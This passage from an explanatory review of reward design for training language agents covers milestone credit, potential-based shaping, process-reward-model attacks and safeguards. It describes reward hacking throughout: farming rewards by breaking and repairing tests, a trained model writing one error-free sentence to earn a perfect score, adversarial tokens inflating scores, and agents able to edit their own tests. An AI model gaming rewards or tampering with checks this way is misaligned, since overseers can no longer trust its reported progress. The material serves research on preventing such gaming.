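Milestones can provide credit in these cases. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) first examined GRPO's shortcomings in ALFWorld, the text simulation of household tasks. At least 39% of the runs completed a milestone but failed the task, and they received the same zero reward as runs that achieved nothing. When different runs took the same action in the same state, GRPO often gave the action positive credit in one run and negative credit in another. At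 the peak, this affected more than 40% of such actions.

Their method, BEACON, cuts each run into segments that end at a milestone, such as picking up the right object. In a completed segment, an action d steps before the milestone earns a reward proportional to 0.95ᵈ. BEACON then compares this reward with the average for the same segment in other runs that reached the same milestone. A good first segment therefore keeps its credit even if the agent later drops the object. BEACON adds this credit to the usual credit for the final outcome.

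The table gives success rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. GiGPO, another method with step-level credit, compares actions that different runs took in the same state.

| Tasks | GRPO | GiGPO | BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, short | 76.7% | 90.7% | 96.8% |
| ALFWorld, long | 53.5% | 79.5% | 92.9% |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 21.1% | 25.8% | 45.3% |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 56.8% | 65.0% | 75.6% |

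BEACON gains 39 points over GRPO on long tasks, but GiGPO gains 26 of those without milestones, and "long" means only that the shortest solution takes more than seven steps. BEACON also assumes that once a run has reached a milestone, the way it got there hardly matters. That is reasonable for picking up a cup, but less so for a software project, where two versions can pass the same tests and one can be much harder to extend.

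### Which progress rewards can an agent farm?

If an agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0.2 each time a failing test starts to pass, it can earn 2 by breaking and repairing the same test ten times, without completing the task. Training will reinforce this behaviour if the agent discovers it.

Potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, removes the incentive. The designer gives every state s a progress score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it. Step t earns Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁), so breaking the test costs as much as repairing it pays. Over a run of T steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

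[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the designer sets the potential to zero once a run has ended, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀). Every run of the task starts from the same state, so every run gets the same total, and the bonus doesn't change the best way to behave. This holds even if the potential is a poor measure of progress. If rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the bonus becomes γΦ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁), and the terms cancel in the same way.

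The best potential would be the value function. In an environment without randomness, the reward for each step would then equal its advantage. A bad potential can't change which behaviour is best, but it can slow learning by rewarding the wrong steps at first.

Setting the final potential to zero has a drawback. A run that fails after making 90% of the progress has to pay back 0.9 at the end, so its total is no better than that of a run that achieved nothing. A method like GRPO, which compares total rewards, would again see eight equal failures. Hu and colleagues therefore let the agent keep part of the final potential. With Y as the outcome, the reward for a run is

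R = Y + 0.25Φ(s_T).

Each of the 1,170 tasks was built backwards from a correct solution, so a program can compare the agent's files with the correct intermediate results after every turn. The potential is the weighted share of these results that the agent has achieved, and a result gets no more credit than its prerequisites.

An agent can't increase this reward by repeating actions, because only the final state counts, and a successful run always earns more than a failed one. But the reward changes the objective, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that always does all the work but never submits it would average 0.25 per run, as would one that succeeds in a fifth of its runs and makes no progress in the rest. Training would treat the two agents as equally good, although the first never succeeds.

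Hu and colleagues compared three rewards while training a 9-billion-parameter model, then tested it on computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The model's average partial-credit score was 0.25 before training. It did not change after training with a reward for success alone, and rose to 0.29 with the progress reward. Given five attempts at each of 18 tasks, the model solved one task (6%) at least once with the success reward and two (11%) with the progress reward. A difference of one task is weak evidence that the progress reward helped the model finish more tasks.

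The third reward was based on the level of the potential after each turn instead of the change. The average score was also 0.29, but the runs became longer, and more of them ran out of space before the agent submitted its work. That fits the theory, since this reward lets an agent keep receiving reward for progress it has already made.

### What happens when a model trains against a learned score?

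Hu and colleagues could compute progress from a known solution. When that isn't possible, developers may use a process reward model as the reward, and the agent can then learn to get high scores from the model without solving the task. In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues tested how easily this happens in mathematical reasoning, not in agents that use tools. They studied two Skywork process reward models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The Skywork models estimate the chance of success, so Tiwari and colleagues scored each solution by its last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

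The first test measured how the scores changed when solutions or questions were edited. Rewording a solution, or making it longer or shorter, changed the scores of the two larger models by less than 0.1 in most cases, as it should. But the models often missed real errors. Replacing the question with an unrelated one, while keeping the solution the same, lowered the average score by only 0.32 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the Skywork model. Inserting an unfounded assumption into the reasoning lowered it by 0.78 for Qwen and 0.15 for Skywork.

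In the second test, a search program looked for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. For the smaller Skywork model, it found 100 tokens that raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the average from 0.31 to 0.92 on eight solutions that the search had not used. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and the Qwen model's fell slightly. This attack needs access to the reward model's internals, so it indicates what is possible more than what an ordinary training run would find.

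In the third and most relevant test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on competition problems with the process reward as its only reward. They also recorded how often its answers were right.

| Reward model | Reward at the start | Reward after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5 billion | about 0.1 | above 0.8 | never above 4% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | not stated | 1.0 | fell to 0% |

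With the Qwen reward, the model learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect. When a score measures only correctness, attempting nothing is the safest strategy. The model's behavior is an extreme version of the early stopping that made a weak agent look accurate in Fan and colleagues' data.

With the Skywork reward, the model wrote long and elaborate solutions that were wrong. To find out how much of the gain in reward was due to style, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. Training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. So 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, depended on the wording. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily due to better mathematics, because rewording keeps any other feature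 that raises the reward, such as a large number of steps.

The set-up made a bad result likely, because the problems were very hard for such a small model and it had little chance of earning reward by solving them. A stronger model might have improved at mathematics as well as at scoring well with the reward model. Even so, the reward rose from 0.1 to 0.8 with almost no gain in accuracy, so a tester who used the same reward model to compare the language model before and after training would have reported great progress.

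### Safeguards in agent training

Tiwari and colleagues propose combining step scores with checks of the final answer. Both agent-training projects do something similar, taking their rewards from programs that check the agent's work rather than from a learned model.

Hu and colleagues also try to cheat their own scoring before training starts. They accept a task only if all 14 attempts to game it score zero and the potential rises steadily along a correct solution. The program that measures progress shares no code with the one that decides whether the run succeeded, so a fault in one doesn't automatically affect the other. The agent can't see either program. These tests rule out the tricks the designers thought of, but the agent may find others during a long training run.

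Yang and colleagues also filter their tasks, using a language model to reject any whose tests leak the answer, allow a shortcut or are too weak to show that the goal was met. After 70 training steps, the agent trained on filtered tasks solved 61.8% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, compared with 59.9% for one trained on an unfiltered set. The difference, about two tasks out of 89, is within the variation between repeated tests of the same agent.

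They also monitor run length. Rewarding the number of passed checks gives an agent a reason to keep working as long as it might pass one more. In trials with a 27-billion-parameter model, the number of turns grew without limit, and a length penalty did not stop this. In the main training run, the average rose from about 10 turns to 21 and then levelled off. On Terminal-Bench, however, the trained agent took 94 turns per task, three times as many as before this training.

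The best evidence that these agents didn't mainly learn to game their rewards comes from benchmarks with separate tests. Yang and colleagues' agent improved from 49.4% to 64.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its average partial-credit score on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench rose from 23.6 to 27.9 points. A 27-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues trained with their progress reward improved from 4% to 10% on 18 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0. Neither result isolates the effect of a safeguard, and Yang and colleagues did not compare their reward for passed checks with a pass-or-fail reward while keeping everything else the same.

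In their set-up, the tests run on the same virtual machine that the agent controls, and nothing detects tampering. An agent that learned to edit the tests could earn full reward without doing the task. Yang and colleagues suggest making the test files read-only and checking that they haven't changed.
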